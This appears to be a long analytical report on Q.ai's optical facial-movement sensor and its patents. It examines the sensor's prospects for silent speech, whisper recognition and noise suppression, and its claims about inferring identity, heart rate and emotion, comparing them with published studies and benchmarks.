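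Radar is probably the most serious rival to Q.ai's laser. It doesn't touch the face, and it can work through clothing or a mask, which would block a laser. Beards may also interfere with it less, since hair reflects radio waves weakly. But a laser measures much smaller movements, and measuring many separate spots on the cheek gives more detail about where the skin moved.

Lasers, radar and cameras miss most of the tongue, though to different degrees, while ultrasound can image it. Casecnikovs and colleagues count about 34 distinguishable tongue positions for the 40 sounds of English, but only 10 to 14 distinguishable lip shapes. A cheek sensor also lacks a front view of the lips.

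A fair comparison of sensors would record the same people with several sensors at once. Ge and colleagues at the University of Glasgow published such recordings in *A comprehensive multimodal dataset for contactless lip reading and acoustic analysis* (2023). They used two kinds of radar, a camera and a laser speckle sensor while 20 people said 5 vowels, 15 words and 16 sentences. Researchers can use the recordings to compare radar with speckle on identical words, but the participants spoke aloud, so the comparison may not hold for silent speech. In the only known study to decode silent words from speckle, researchers aimed the laser at the scalp and distinguished only "yes" from "no".

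On this evidence, a cheek sensor could plausibly recognise a few dozen mouthed commands with an error rate of 5% to 10% if the user has calibrated it and is sitting still. EchoSpeech achieved this with a cheaper way of sensing skin movement, although its sound waves also reached parts of the face that a cheek sensor would miss. Free dictation with fewer than one word in ten wrong would be remarkable, since sensors with a better view of the mouth or tongue have barely achieved it. There is too little evidence to suggest a figure for subvocal speech, in which the skin hardly moves.

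### Products announced in late 2026

Two startups may sell this technology before Apple does. One of them, Subvocal, makes glasses that use radar to follow the muscles around the mouth and turn silently mouthed words into text. Customers can already order the glasses, and the company expects to ship them in the first quarter of 2027, according to *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without speaking a word* (Schenck, 2026). *Subvocal's glasses promise to let you talk to your computer* (Mangalam, 2026) presents them as a silent alternative to dictation software. For that, they would have to transcribe whatever the user mouths, not just recognise a list of commands.

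The other startup, Tacit, is taking reservations for headphones that sense speech with radio waves. Its co-founder Guy Wilson was one of the researchers behind MONA LISA. In *Chasing silent speech*, Wilson (2026) describes how the company gave up on electrode patches for the face after years of work and made "a hard pivot to radio sensing". He also mentions skin rashes from liquid gallium. Wilson is promoting a product, but his move away from electrodes after getting such a good result with them supports Q.ai's choice of a sensor that doesn't touch the face, though not its choice of a laser.

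TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026) reports that Tacit is also building its training dataset from scratch, because such data barely exists, and that its working day runs from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. If Q.ai really had several thousand hours of recordings in 2022, they may be part of what Apple paid for.

AlterEgo is now a company, based in Boston and led by Arnav Kapur, who developed the original headset at MIT. Axios' *Startup lets you query AI with silent speech* (2025) describes a video in which Kapur uses a prototype to take notes and ask an AI agent questions without making a sound. The video is evidence that the prototype can work for an experienced user, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a first-time user could get the same result.

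There is no known independent test of the Subvocal glasses or the Tacit headphones. Once they ship, reviewers could run a useful test by asking people who supplied no training data to dictate unfamiliar sentences, and to do so again the next day after taking the device off and putting it back on.

### People who cannot speak aloud

Silent speech could matter most to people who have lost their voices. Among them, the best results come from people who have had a laryngectomy, the surgical removal of the larynx, usually because of cancer. They lose the vocal folds but can still move the lips, jaw and tongue. Xu and colleagues list a 2017 study in which a system using electrodes on the skin recognised these patients' speech with a word error rate of 8.9% to 13.6%, from a vocabulary of 2,500 words. That is about as accurate as MONA LISA, although with a limited vocabulary. In another study on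 their list, a system using an electrode patch resembling a temporary tattoo recognised 11 commands with 89% to 92% accuracy.

A cheek sensor would probably work for many of these patients, since the muscles it depends on still move the skin. It is less likely to work for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. AlterEgo's company has suggested ALS and multiple sclerosis as uses for its headset, but in ALS the movements may become weaker and slower until a sensor on or near the face can no longer detect them. A brain implant can still work at that stage, though it requires surgery. Xu and colleagues report a word error rate of 2.5% for an ALS patient using an implant with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

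Results from healthy volunteers can therefore be misleading, and it is sometimes hard to tell who the volunteers were. The review by Xu and colleagues labels the population for MONA LISA's 12.2% result as "Impaired". But that result comes from Gaddy and Klein's recordings, whose speaker recorded many hours of ordinary audible speech, and the same review lists other results from those recordings as coming from a healthy speaker. The 12.2% figure is not evidence that the system works for people with impaired speech.

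Li and colleagues tested TongueBoard on four people, using 21 silent words. It was 91% accurate for two native English speakers and 78% accurate for two non-native speakers with severe hearing loss, so the error rate rose from 9% to 22%, more than double. The difference could be due to hearing loss, language background or simply individual differences among the four people.

Calibration is also difficult because Q.ai's usual method needs the sound of the wearer's own voice. Xu and colleagues point out the same problem in other systems. Q.ai proposes using a network trained on other people instead, but this would work better for someone who moves their mouth normally than for someone whose face is partly paralysed after a stroke.

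A short list of personal commands may be more realistic for such users. Xu and colleagues describe LipLearner, a lip-reading system that learned to recognise a user's own commands from as little as six minutes of recordings. A patient could record a few requests, such as "water" or "turn me over", using whatever movements they can still make. These wouldn't have to resemble anyone else's, but they would have to differ from one another and stay the same from day to day. If the disease is getting worse, the movements will soon change, so the patient would have to record them again from time to time.

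These users may also accept more errors than Apple's other customers would. According to Xu and colleagues, people with ALS or locked-in syndrome usually manage fewer than ten words a minute with existing communication aids. A device that gets one word in five wrong could still be several times faster than that, even with the time spent correcting mistakes, though it would be tiresome for someone who could type the message instead.

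## Understanding whispers and isolating a voice in noise

Apple named two uses, understanding whispers and improving sound in difficult surroundings. In both, the wearer makes a sound that a microphone can record. An optical sensor would only have to add to the microphone's signal, which would be easier than reading silent speech.

### The acoustics of a whisper

When a man says "ah" aloud, his vocal folds might open and close 120 times a second. The sound then has energy at 120 Hz, 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on, and the regular spacing gives the voice its pitch. When he whispers "ah", he holds the folds still and pushes air through a narrow gap between them. The turbulent air makes a hiss with energy spread across many frequencies without regular spacing, so a whisper has no pitch.

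People can understand whispers because the mouth shapes the hiss of a whisper much as it shapes the voice. But whispering changes the formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. According to *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025), the structures just above the vocal folds narrow and press down on them, and the lower formants become less distinct and tend to move to higher frequencies. Vowels also last longer.

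A whisper is much quieter than ordinary speech, often by around 20 decibels, and loses most of its energy at low frequencies, where ordinary speech is strongest, so its spectrum is flatter. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) notes that voiced consonants, such as "b" and "z", lose low-frequency energy too. Whispering also removes pitch, which is especially a problem in Mandarin, where pitch is the main difference between the words for "mother" and "horse".

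### How well recognisers handle whispers

Whispering alters the patterns that a recogniser learns from ordinary speech. Some of what it learns still applies, because ordinary speech contains voiceless consonants, which people produce with the same kind of turbulent air. More whispered training data would help, but *WhispSynth* (2026) describes the public collections as small, uneven in quality and limited in their range of speakers. It therefore combines speech synthesis with a method of removing pitch to produce about 118 hours of artificial whispering.

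Training on real whispers in one language can help a recogniser understand whispers in another. In *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on whispered Mandarin and then on a small English collection. Compared with the original model, its word error rate on English whispers fell by 1.85% for American accents and 7.40% for Singaporean ones.

The best current systems hardly need this help in a quiet room. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems in October and November 2026. For one test they used studio recordings of 107 people reading the same passage, first normally and then in a whisper. Some of the results were:

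| System | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, whispered | Missing words, whispered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Whisper with a speech detector in front | 1.0% | 42.9% | 39.1% |

The passage is well known and the studio was soundproof, so these error rates are lower than a user should expect. The differences between systems are more informative. Where whispering caused many errors, nearly all were missing words rather than wrong ones.

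The last row suggests that the cause was the voice activity detector, a program that estimates whether a recording contains speech. In this setup, it removed whatever it classed as silence before the audio reached the recogniser, including a lot of whispering. Mansoor and colleagues found the same kind of fault in their own installation of another model, Qwen3-ASR. On a separate set of 16 whispered clips, the model missed 32.2% of the words, but only 5.7% after they relaxed the detector's settings. The change did not increase the model's errors on ordinary speech.

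Apple's earphones seem to have a similar problem. In *NasoVoce*, Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang (2026) describe a microphone and a vibration sensor that fit in the nose pads of glasses. In a train carriage, they compared these sensors with Voice Isolation, Apple's feature for removing background sound, on AirPods Pro 2. Voice Isolation worked well for ordinary speech but removed whispers almost completely, presumably because the software treated their hiss as noise. They give no measurements for this comparison, and the earphones were not Apple's newest.

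An optical sensor would be useful here because people move their lips and jaw fully when they whisper, so skin movement could show that the wearer is speaking however quiet the sound is. In a quiet room, though, Apple could probably fix much of the problem by changing its software. The sensor would be more valuable in a noisy room, where making the speech detector more sensitive would also make it pick up other people's conversations.

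### Several sounds at one microphone

A microphone measures air pressure, and the pressures from different sounds simply add up. In a café, the wearer's voice, the conversation at the next table and the coffee machine all reach the microphone as one signal. Engineers describe how badly the noise interferes with the voice by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the wanted sound (*P*ₛ) with the power of everything else (*P*ₙ), in decibels (dB):

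SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*ₛ / *P*ₙ)

Suppose the wearer's voice reaches the microphone with ten times the power of the café noise. The SNR is 10 log₁₀(10), or 10 dB. If she drops to a whisper with a hundredth of that power, the noise is ten times as powerful as her whisper, and the SNR is −10 dB.

That drop can make speech recognition useless. *Candor-LR* (2026) reports tests on speech mixed with babble, the sound of many people talking at once. At an SNR of 10 dB, the word error rate was about 8% for recorded talks and 35% for conversation. At −10 dB, the rates were 101% and 127%, meaning the recogniser made more errors than there were words. The speakers in these tests were talking normally, and whispers would probably be harder to recognise at the same SNR.

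Earphones already use several microphones to reduce noise. In a method called beamforming, software compares when a sound reaches each microphone and strengthens sound from one direction. *VibOmni* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this works less well when the microphones are close together. If two microphones are 2 cm apart, a sound reaches one at most 58 millionths of a second before the other. At 500 Hz this is 3% of a cycle, so sounds from different directions look almost the same to the software. The microphones are also some distance from the mouth, and a neighbour's voice may come from the direction the software strengthens.

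Another approach is to measure vibrations that travel from the vocal folds through the wearer's head. In an earbud, an accelerometer usually picks these up from the casing, according to *Sensing Bone-Conducted Speech with Earbuds* (2026). The researchers attached one to AirPods Pro and played a recorded voice from a loudspeaker a metre away. The loudspeaker spoiled the microphone recording but did not affect the vibration signal. However, their sensor recorded nothing above 800 Hz, so it missed much of what distinguishes consonants. Walking added noise, but mostly at frequencies below the voice.

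He and colleagues combined the vibrations with the microphone's signal and reduced the word error rate by about 40%, a large improvement for a sensor that many earphones already contain. But bone conduction depends mainly on vocal fold vibration, so it is least useful for whispers. Rekimoto and colleagues used a more sensitive sensor on the bridge of the nose and still found that whispers produced only small vibrations. Their system became considerably worse at recognising whispers as the noise grew.

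A third method is a learned filter, a neural network trained on speech mixed with noise. Many such filters divide the sound into short time segments and narrow frequency bands, then turn each piece down by a different amount. Ideally, a piece in which the voice has three times the power of the noise keeps three quarters of its power, and a piece that contains only noise is removed. This works well against steady noise such as a fan, but to remove another voice, the network first needs information identifying which voice to keep.

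One option is to give the network a sample of the wearer's voice. But a whisper lacks the pitch that helps identify the speaker, and some of its other features also change. The filter may also work less well in surroundings that differ from its training data. Beamforming, bone conduction and learned filters all help with ordinary speech in moderate noise, but each loses much of what it relies on when the wearer whispers among other voices.

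### Q.ai's patent on suppressing other sounds

Q.ai's answer is in US 12,205,595, "Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice". Patent Leaderboard's *Aviad Maizels*, a list of the chief executive's patents, dates the grant to 21 January 2025 and names his two co-founders as fellow inventors. The method in the specification has four steps:

1. A laser lights the wearer's face, and a detector records the reflections.
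2. Software works out from the skin movements when the wearer is speaking.
3. It matches this timing to the microphone's recording, to find the parts that contain the wearer's words.
4. It outputs those parts and leaves out the rest.

The specification also describes turning the microphone on when facial movements show that speech is about to begin and off during pauses, which would save power and reduce noise. In another variant, the wearer can let a chosen person's voice through, such as a colleague at the same table who wants to join the call.

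In a hypothetical ten-second stretch of a phone call from a café, the wearer listens for the first three seconds while a machine grinds coffee. She then takes four seconds to say, "Could we meet on Thursday instead?" As she says "Thursday", a man at the next table says "Tuesday". She is silent for the last three seconds, during which somebody drops a cup.

The timing method removes the sounds of the coffee grinder and the cup, because her face shows no speech at those moments. It keeps everything in the four seconds when she spoke, including the man's "Tuesday". Because they spoke at the same time, opening and closing the microphone can't separate their voices, and the person at the other end may hear both days at once.

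Averaging the SNR over the whole recording could hide this failure. Suppose the café also has a steady background murmur as powerful as her voice, so the SNR is 0 dB while she speaks. Ignoring the other sounds, the murmur lasts all ten seconds and her speech only four, so the average SNR is 10 log₁₀(4/10), or about −4 dB. When the software cuts the parts where she is silent, the average rises by about 4 dB, to 0 dB, but her words are as hard to make out as before.

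Knowing when the wearer is speaking is still useful. It would stop a voice assistant from taking the neighbour's remark as a command while she was silent. A filter can also measure the murmur while she is silent and subtract a similar amount when she speaks. This works for steady sounds but does little to remove the voice of the man who says "Tuesday", because his speech can't be predicted from the noise measured beforehand.

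Using a body signal for this purpose is not new. Burnett and Breitfeller (2015), in *Voice activity detector (VAD)--based multiple-microphone acoustic noise suppression*, describe a system that uses vibration of the wearer's tissue to detect when the wearer is voicing sounds. AliphCom, which made Jawbone headsets, owned their patent. Q.ai's version should have an advantage with whispers, which involve no voicing but plenty of facial movement.

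It could also open the microphone sooner, because the lips start moving before the sound. A detector that relies on sound has to record some speech before it can react, so it may cut off the first consonant. Words can also be lost at the end of a sentence. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, two of the systems dropped the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered clips, and nothing in the text showed that they were missing. But smiling and chewing move the same skin, and a device that mistook them for speech would let the café noise back in.

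### Decoding skin and sound together

The same specification describes a more ambitious system that works out the words from the light and the sound together. In its example, a person says "Hello, my name is John Doe" and a loud crash drowns out "name". The microphone picks up the other words, and the skin movements help the software fill in the missing one.

The two signals could also settle the argument between "Thursday" and "Tuesday". If noise in one signal is unrelated to noise in the other, software can combine them by multiplication:

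*P*(word | sound, skin) ∝ *P*(sound | word) × *P*(skin | word) × *P*(word)

The left side is the probability of a word given both signals. The first two terms on the right measure how well each signal fits the word, and the last is how likely the word was beforehand. Suppose the muddled sound fits "Tuesday" twice as well as "Thursday", because the man was louder, but the skin signal fits "Thursday" four times as well as "Tuesday", because the wearer didn't round her lips for the "oo" in "Tuesday". If both days were equally likely beforehand, "Thursday" is twice as probable as "Tuesday", or 67% to 33%. The skin signal could therefore correct the mistake even if it were far too vague for dictation on its own.

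There is no published test of this with Q.ai's sensor. The nearest large body of evidence comes from audio-visual speech recognition, in which software combines sound with video of the speaker's lips. Kwak, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *LRS-VoxMM*, tested several such systems on 2,146 clips of conversation from YouTube, with different kinds of added interference. The results for one of them, Llama-AVSR, show how much the lips helped:

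| Condition | Errors from sound only | Errors from sound and lips | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 11.8% | 11.4% | 4% |
| Noise, −5 to 0 dB | 15.9% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Noise, 5 to 15 dB, with echo and missing frequencies | 57.6% | 34.0% | 41% |
| Noise, −5 to 0 dB, with echo and missing frequencies | 64.4% | 36.6% | 43% |

The system got 71% of the words wrong when it read only the lips. Adding this very poor signal to very poor sound still removed more than two fifths of the errors it made with the sound alone. That is encouraging for Q.ai, whose sensor probably can't match a good microphone in a quiet room but doesn't have to in order to be useful.

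But the gains were largest in conditions not much like a phone call on earphones. Echo greatly harms recognition when the microphone is across the room, whereas an earphone is close to the mouth and picks up little of it. With noise but no echo, using lip movements removed only a tenth of the errors. Lip movements might help more with babble, which interferes with recognition much more than most everyday noise. Mansoor and colleagues found word error rates between 38.7% and 94.9% for current dictation systems with babble in the room, though their study also used a distant microphone.

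Adding a second signal can also make recognition worse. *AVSRBench* (2026) reports tests on short, artificial commands such as "place blue in b 7 please", which were unlike the systems' training data. Adding video of the lips raised Llama-AVSR's word error rate from 42% to 84% and Auto-AVSR's from 13% to 21%. In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026), adding lip video cut a third system's error rate from 2.0% to 1.5% on familiar material, but only from 23.6% to 23.5% on a new collection.

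Q.ai's device would have the advantage of training on its owner's face and voice. But an earphone that sits differently from day to day also produces unfamiliar data, and the software would need to detect when the skin signal had become misleading. Rekimoto and colleagues had a similar problem with the microphone signal. When the noise was 10 dB louder than the speech, their vibration sensor did better alone than with the microphone. They suggest measuring the noise continually and changing which sensors the system uses.

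EarSE, a device closer to Q.ai's, follows the movements of speech with ultrasound. It reduced the word error rate by 22% to 66%, according to *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025). Because EarSE senses facial movement without a camera in front of the mouth, its results are probably a better guide than lip-reading results to what a cheek sensor could add.

### A cleaned voice or a synthetic one

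Once the device has separated the wearer's voice from the noise, it can send the other person either a cleaned recording or a generated voice. A simple filter only turns down parts of the recording, so the listener still hears the wearer's own voice, perhaps with a muffled consonant or faint sound from the next table.

To produce a synthetic voice, the device recognises the words and generates new speech from them. Q.ai's specification includes this as a form of noise suppression. The new voice could imitate the wearer's or a celebrity's, or speak a translation. It would contain no background noise, because none of the sound would come from the microphone.

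That would make the call more pleasant, but would also hide mistakes. If the software chose "Tuesday" in the example above, the listener would hear "Tuesday" clearly in the wearer's voice. With a cleaned recording, the listener would probably find the word unclear, know to doubt it, and ask the wearer which day she meant.

A synthetic voice may leave out meaningful sounds along with the noise. The specification describes removing the wearer's non-verbal interjections, but an "mm" is sometimes the answer to a question. Hesitations may also be lost, and a "yes" after a long pause doesn't mean the same as an immediate one. Software could try to copy the original timing and tone, but it would have to extract them from the noisy recording that the synthetic voice was meant to replace.

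Synthesis also takes time. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, the final text typically appeared 313 to 760 milliseconds after a recording ended, and generating a voice for a phone call would take additional time. A filter can in principle process each short slice of sound as it arrives, but some filters are still slow. The one Rekimoto and colleagues built took 137 milliseconds on average, and they had not yet made it run on continuous speech.

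Whispers blur the distinction between cleaning and synthesis. A person who whispers into a phone on a train may want to sound normal to the caller, so the software would have to add the pitch that the whisper lacked. It would keep the speaker's words and timing but guess how the pitch should rise and fall. "You're coming on Friday" can be a statement or a question depending on whether the pitch rises at the end, so a wrong guess would change the meaning for the caller.

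The device could also mix the two. In the example with the crash, it might send the recording of five words and synthesise only "name". This would probably sound the most natural and would keep most of the speaker's expression. But a caller could easily mistake the whole sentence for a recording, and if the software had filled in the wrong word, the caller couldn't tell from the sound which word it was.

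### Which use might come first

Apple seems likely to use Q.ai's technology for whispers and noise before it offers silent dictation, because Apple named those uses and they would improve products people already own. Nellis notes that in 2025 Apple gave AirPods a feature that translates speech between languages, which depends on picking out a voice wherever the wearer is.

The technical risk is also much lower. If the optical sensor slips or a beard blocks it, the earphone still has its microphones and works about as well as it does now, whereas a silent-speech device would produce no words or the wrong ones. Noise suppression might only require the sensor to detect whether the wearer is speaking, which is far easier than distinguishing thousands of words by how they move the cheek.

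Training is also easier. Someone making a call in a café is speaking aloud, so their facial movements should be close to those in the audible speech the device learned from. Whispering may differ more, but the device can still get labels from the sound of a whisper in a quiet room.

The main argument against this view is that a laser and a camera are an expensive way to detect whether someone is talking. AirPods already contain an accelerometer that detects speech. *A Survey of Earable Technology* lists a bone-conduction detector that is right 95% of the time and uses 14 microjoules per decision. A laser has to outperform these sensors by enough to justify its price and its drain on a very small battery. It may not do so for ordinary speech, and better software may be enough for whispers in a quiet room.

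The sensor has its clearest advantage with whispers in noisy places. Rekimoto and colleagues doubt that people have much need for this, since anyone surrounded by noise can simply talk normally. That's a fair point about people who whisper to avoid disturbing others, but people also whisper to keep things private. For example, a passenger who has to give her date of birth to a bank on a crowded, noisy train still wants to whisper it.

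The price also suggests that Apple wanted more than a better voice filter, since even the lowest reported figure is a lot to pay for one. But the price tells us more about Apple's eventual aims than about its first product. Apple could sell the sensor for calls and whispers, learn how it works on real faces, and add silent-speech features later through software.

A short list of silent commands could arrive at the same time, because it needs the same hardware and comparable devices already recognise a few dozen commands fairly well. Mouthing "not now" to decline a call is a much smaller step from noise suppression than silently dictating a letter. If Apple puts the sensor in a product, the first version is therefore more likely to use it for calls, whispers and perhaps a handful of such commands than for free silent dictation. This forecast could be wrong if Apple decides that these modest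 uses don't justify the sensor's cost and waits until silent speech works well enough to sell.

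## Inferring identity, vital signs and emotion from the face

An earphone that records cheek movement during calls would pick up more than speech. The abstract of Wexler's application lists the wearer's identity, emotional state, heart rate and respiration rate among the things that software could extract from the same reflected light. Emotion is harder to check than identity or pulse. A tester can compare an identity with a record of who was wearing the earphone, and a pulse with a reading from electrodes on the chest. But no instrument measures an emotion such as anger, so researchers have to rely on what people report and how they behave, and the two sometimes disagree.

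### Recognising the wearer

Q.ai has at least two US patents on identifying users. "Using facial skin micromovements to identify a user" is dated 4 February 2025, according to Trea. The other, by Maizels, Wexler and Barliya (2024), covers continuous authentication, which checks the wearer's identity throughout a transaction, not only at the start.

To identify someone, the device stores a sample of that person's facial movements and later compares new movements with it. If they match, it might unlock a computer, approve a payment or give access to private information. If they don't, it might report that the computer is still locked. The wearer could also pronounce a password. When the match is uncertain, the device keeps collecting movements until it reaches a set level of certainty.

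According to the specification that Q.ai's later patents share, people differ in how strongly and in what order they activate their facial muscles, and in the muscle fibres, fat and blood vessels under the skin. The specification compares these differences to the iris, which may be unique to each person and stable for life.

This comparison seems too generous, because a dentist's injection or a bad night's sleep can change how a face moves but not the pattern of the iris. Q.ai also applied to patent a way of detecting changes in a person's neuromuscular activity over time by comparing new skin movements with an earlier baseline. If the movements change enough to be worth monitoring, a login based on them has to allow for those changes without also accepting other people.

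Continuous authentication repeats the comparison. During a phone call to a bank, for example, the software might check the caller's facial movements every few seconds. If they stopped matching, it could alert the bank or block the transfer. The specification mentions online exams and betting sessions as other uses.

AirPods already detect when someone takes them out, so a device could catch a change of wearer more simply by requiring a new login each time. Continuous checking would be more useful against an impostor who isn't wearing the earphone, such as someone who feeds a cloned voice into the call. To catch that impostor, the software has to match the sound to the face, which is close to the subject of the application that the US examiner rejected seven times.

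Two error rates would show how well the identification works. The false match rate is the share of other people's attempts that the device accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so both are needed to judge the device. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone with Face ID at less than one in a million. Neither Apple nor Q.ai appears to have published either rate for identification from facial skin movements.

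Continuous checking makes false rejections much more troublesome. Suppose a device checks every ten seconds, or 360 times in an hour's call, and wrongly rejects its owner 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 97%. Waiting for three rejections in a row would cut this to about 0.04%, but an impostor would then have up to half a minute before the alarm. Errors also tend to come in runs, since a loose earphone can spoil many checks in a row, so the real chance of a false alarm could be far higher than 0.04%.

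A useful test would follow the same people for months, have them take the earphone out and put it back between sessions, and include silence, eating and illness as well as speech. It would also need attackers who imitate the owner or replay a recorded signal. Testing a one-in-a-million claim takes a very large number of comparisons between different people, more than a study of 20 volunteers can provide.

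Other developers also want to identify people from signals that a wearable already collects. Rutgers' *Vital Sign Harmonic Authentication for Extended Reality (XR)* lists a 2025 paper on recognising headset users from the vibrations of their vital signs. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation's *BioFace-3D* describes a single earpiece that tracks 53 points on the face and also authenticates its wearer. A cheek sensor could therefore plausibly identify its wearer as well, though perhaps not securely enough to replace a fingerprint or Face ID.

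### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries, which widen slightly and push on the tissue around them. The facial artery crosses the edge of the jaw and runs up past the corner of the mouth, so it lies under the part of the face that Q.ai's sensor records. The skin above it rises and falls a little with every beat.

In the earlier example of a sensor 1 cm from the cheek, each speckle grain was 60 micrometres wide. Suppose a pulse lifts one side of a 1 cm patch of skin 3 micrometres above the other. The patch tilts by 0.0003 radians, and the speckle pattern shifts by 2 × 0.0003 × 10 mm, or 6 micrometres. This is a tenth of a grain, but software can measure shifts that small by matching whole images, and the movement repeats about once a second.

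The device's frame rate is also high enough. A heart beating 72 times a minute produces a movement at 1.2 Hz, and even the idle mode's 20 frames a second can capture movements up to 10 Hz. The device mainly needs to measure for long enough. If it misses one beat in a 10-second count, its estimate is wrong by 6 beats a minute, but over 30 seconds the same mistake produces an error of only 2.

Researchers have used speckle this way since at least 2009, when Zalevsky's team reported recovering heartbeats in the same paper in which they recovered speech from a distance. In *Non-contact cardiac activity monitoring using optical speckle-tolerant pulsed laser vibrometer* (2023), Wang, Trivedi and colleagues detected heart activity from skin all over the body, even through clothing and shoes. Their laser measures vibration directly, and speckle is a source of noise, so the result is better evidence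 that a heartbeat moves the skin than that Q.ai's method can measure the movement.

Some of the clearest accuracy figures for readings taken from the face come from ordinary cameras. In *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation*, Poh, McDuff and Picard (2010) filmed 12 people with a webcam and measured their pulse from the slight change in skin colour as blood arrived. The typical error (root mean square), compared with a finger sensor, was about 2.3 beats a minute when people sat still and 4.6 when they moved.

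Balakrishnan, Durand and Guttag (2013), in *Detecting Pulse from Head Motions in Video*, measured heart rate from movement instead. Blood arriving from the heart makes the head nod imperceptibly, and the heart rates they calculated from this motion for 18 people were nearly identical to those from an electrocardiogram. An earphone can't make much use of the nodding because its sensor moves with the head, so it would have to measure how the cheek moves relative to the ear.

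Breathing is probably harder to measure from the face. An adult at rest takes about 12 to 20 breaths a minute, and each one moves the chest far more than the cheek. The specification lists breathing among the activities that disturb the speech signal and that the software should filter out. If the software can isolate that disturbance, it can also use it to count breaths.

Talking interferes with measuring both heart rate and breathing. Stressed syllables often come once or twice a second, close to the rate of a heartbeat, and phrases come every few seconds, close to the rate of breathing. People also breathe differently when they speak. The device could wait until the wearer was silent, but walking would still shake it once or twice a second. According to the specification, walking increases the signal-to-noise ratio by 20% to 50%. The inventors presumably meant a decrease, and they don't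 describe any measurement behind the figure.

A tester could settle all of this in an afternoon with a chest strap and a few dozen people. But Apple has little need of a laser to measure heart rate. AirPods Pro 3, released in September 2025, already do so with infrared light inside the ear, where they press against the skin and block out daylight. The specification describes using heart rate from a separate monitor as a clue that the wearer is exercising, and adds that a sensor of light reflected from the face could also measure heart rate.

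### What the filings contain about emotion

Wexler's abstract mentions "an emotional state of the individual" without elaborating. The specification gives much more detail on what a device might do after detecting the wearer's emotion than on how it would detect it.

One patent application, published on 20 March 2025, describes an avatar that copies the wearer's facial expressions. The software looks up the wearer's skin movements in a stored set of links between movements and emotional states, then changes the avatar to match. If the cheek moves upward, the software registers a smile and the avatar smiles. The avatar might also turn pink for embarrassment, blue for sadness, and red or orange for anger. The specification also lists guilt, jealousy and envy as examples of emotional states, but doesn't describe any facial movements for them.

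Another application covers engagement, or how much attention a person is giving to something. The device estimates engagement from skin movements and uses the result to choose how to present a call or message. It might send a call to voicemail while the wearer is concentrating, hold back a text until a quieter moment, or enlarge the type for someone who seems tired. The specification gives an example reading of 80% engaged, 85% pondering and 50% anxious.

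These percentages have no obvious meaning. Peng, Chen and colleagues point out in *Predicting Students' Attention Level with Interpretable Facial and Head Dynamic Features* that researchers have yet to agree on how to define engagement or measure it reliably. A device could still learn to predict when its owner is likely to answer the phone. That behaviour is easy to check, and the device wouldn't need to know whether the owner was pondering.

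The application on reactions to content describes a device that looks for micro-expressions, brief and slight facial movements that an onlooker may not see, while someone watches a video or reads a post. From these it infers an unspoken reaction, such as interest, boredom or frustration. The device might then speed up a podcast that bores the wearer, add a smiling emoji to a chat, offer a coupon for an advertised product, or report the reaction to whoever supplied the content. In one example, a person's excitement about posts usually scores between 50 and 60, and the device reposts one that scores 90.

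The specification also suggests using these reactions to tell whether a person is lying. It says micro-expressions reveal people's true reactions because they "bypass the filters of conscious control", but cites no experiment. It says the correlations between micro-expressions and reactions "can be determined empirically" and suggests training the software on matched examples, but reports no dataset, participants or error rates for this.

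The most specific example describes confusion as a sequence of three movements: the eyebrows draw together, the forehead rises and wrinkles, and the eyes narrow. The earphone would have trouble detecting these because its sensor points at the cheek. A version built into glasses would be better placed to detect them if its sensors pointed at the eyes and forehead.

Trea's list, which runs to April 2025, shows the two identity filings as granted patents and the avatar, engagement and reaction filings only as applications. Apple hasn't announced plans to use any of them.

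The idea of reading emotion from speckle is also much older than Q.ai. *Robust and low cost optical system for sensing stress, emotion and deception* (Rice and Dunbridge, 2008), a patent belonging to the defence company Northrop Grumman, describes imaging almost the whole face with laser speckle. Software compares the movements with a database and reports on the person's emotional and physical condition. The database can use the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements that the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues first published in 1978.

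Rice and Dunbridge wanted to measure the whole face because earlier laser instruments could measure only one point at a time. They considered this a serious limitation since, by their account, an emotion involves coordinated movements among more than twenty groups of muscles, often for only about 300 milliseconds. Q.ai's sensor has a milder form of the same limitation because it measures many points, but all on one part of the face.

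### From a movement to a feeling

A device can use several different observations to report that someone is happy, and it might get all but the last one right.

| What the device reports | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The cheek rose by 2 mm | A second instrument that measures the skin |
| The wearer smiled | Trained observers watching a video |
| The wearer's body is aroused | Heart rate, sweating and similar measurements |
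| The wearer is happy | The wearer's own report, and behaviour that fits it |

Arousal here means bodily activation, such as a faster pulse, and doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses, and did not find a distinct pattern for each emotion. Measuring the pulse as well as the face would therefore help the device tell calm from excitement, but would help much less in telling anger from fear.

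Inferring happiness from a smile requires assuming that emotions produce typical facial movements, that those movements rarely have other causes, and that both are true across people and cultures. The software also has to separate these movements from the ones made in speaking.

A staff member at HTX, a Singaporean government technology agency, stated the first assumption in its strongest form, telling the agency that a person who feels an emotion will always show at least one typical muscle movement, however briefly and however hard they try to hide it. HTX is developing software to find such movements in video of interviews.

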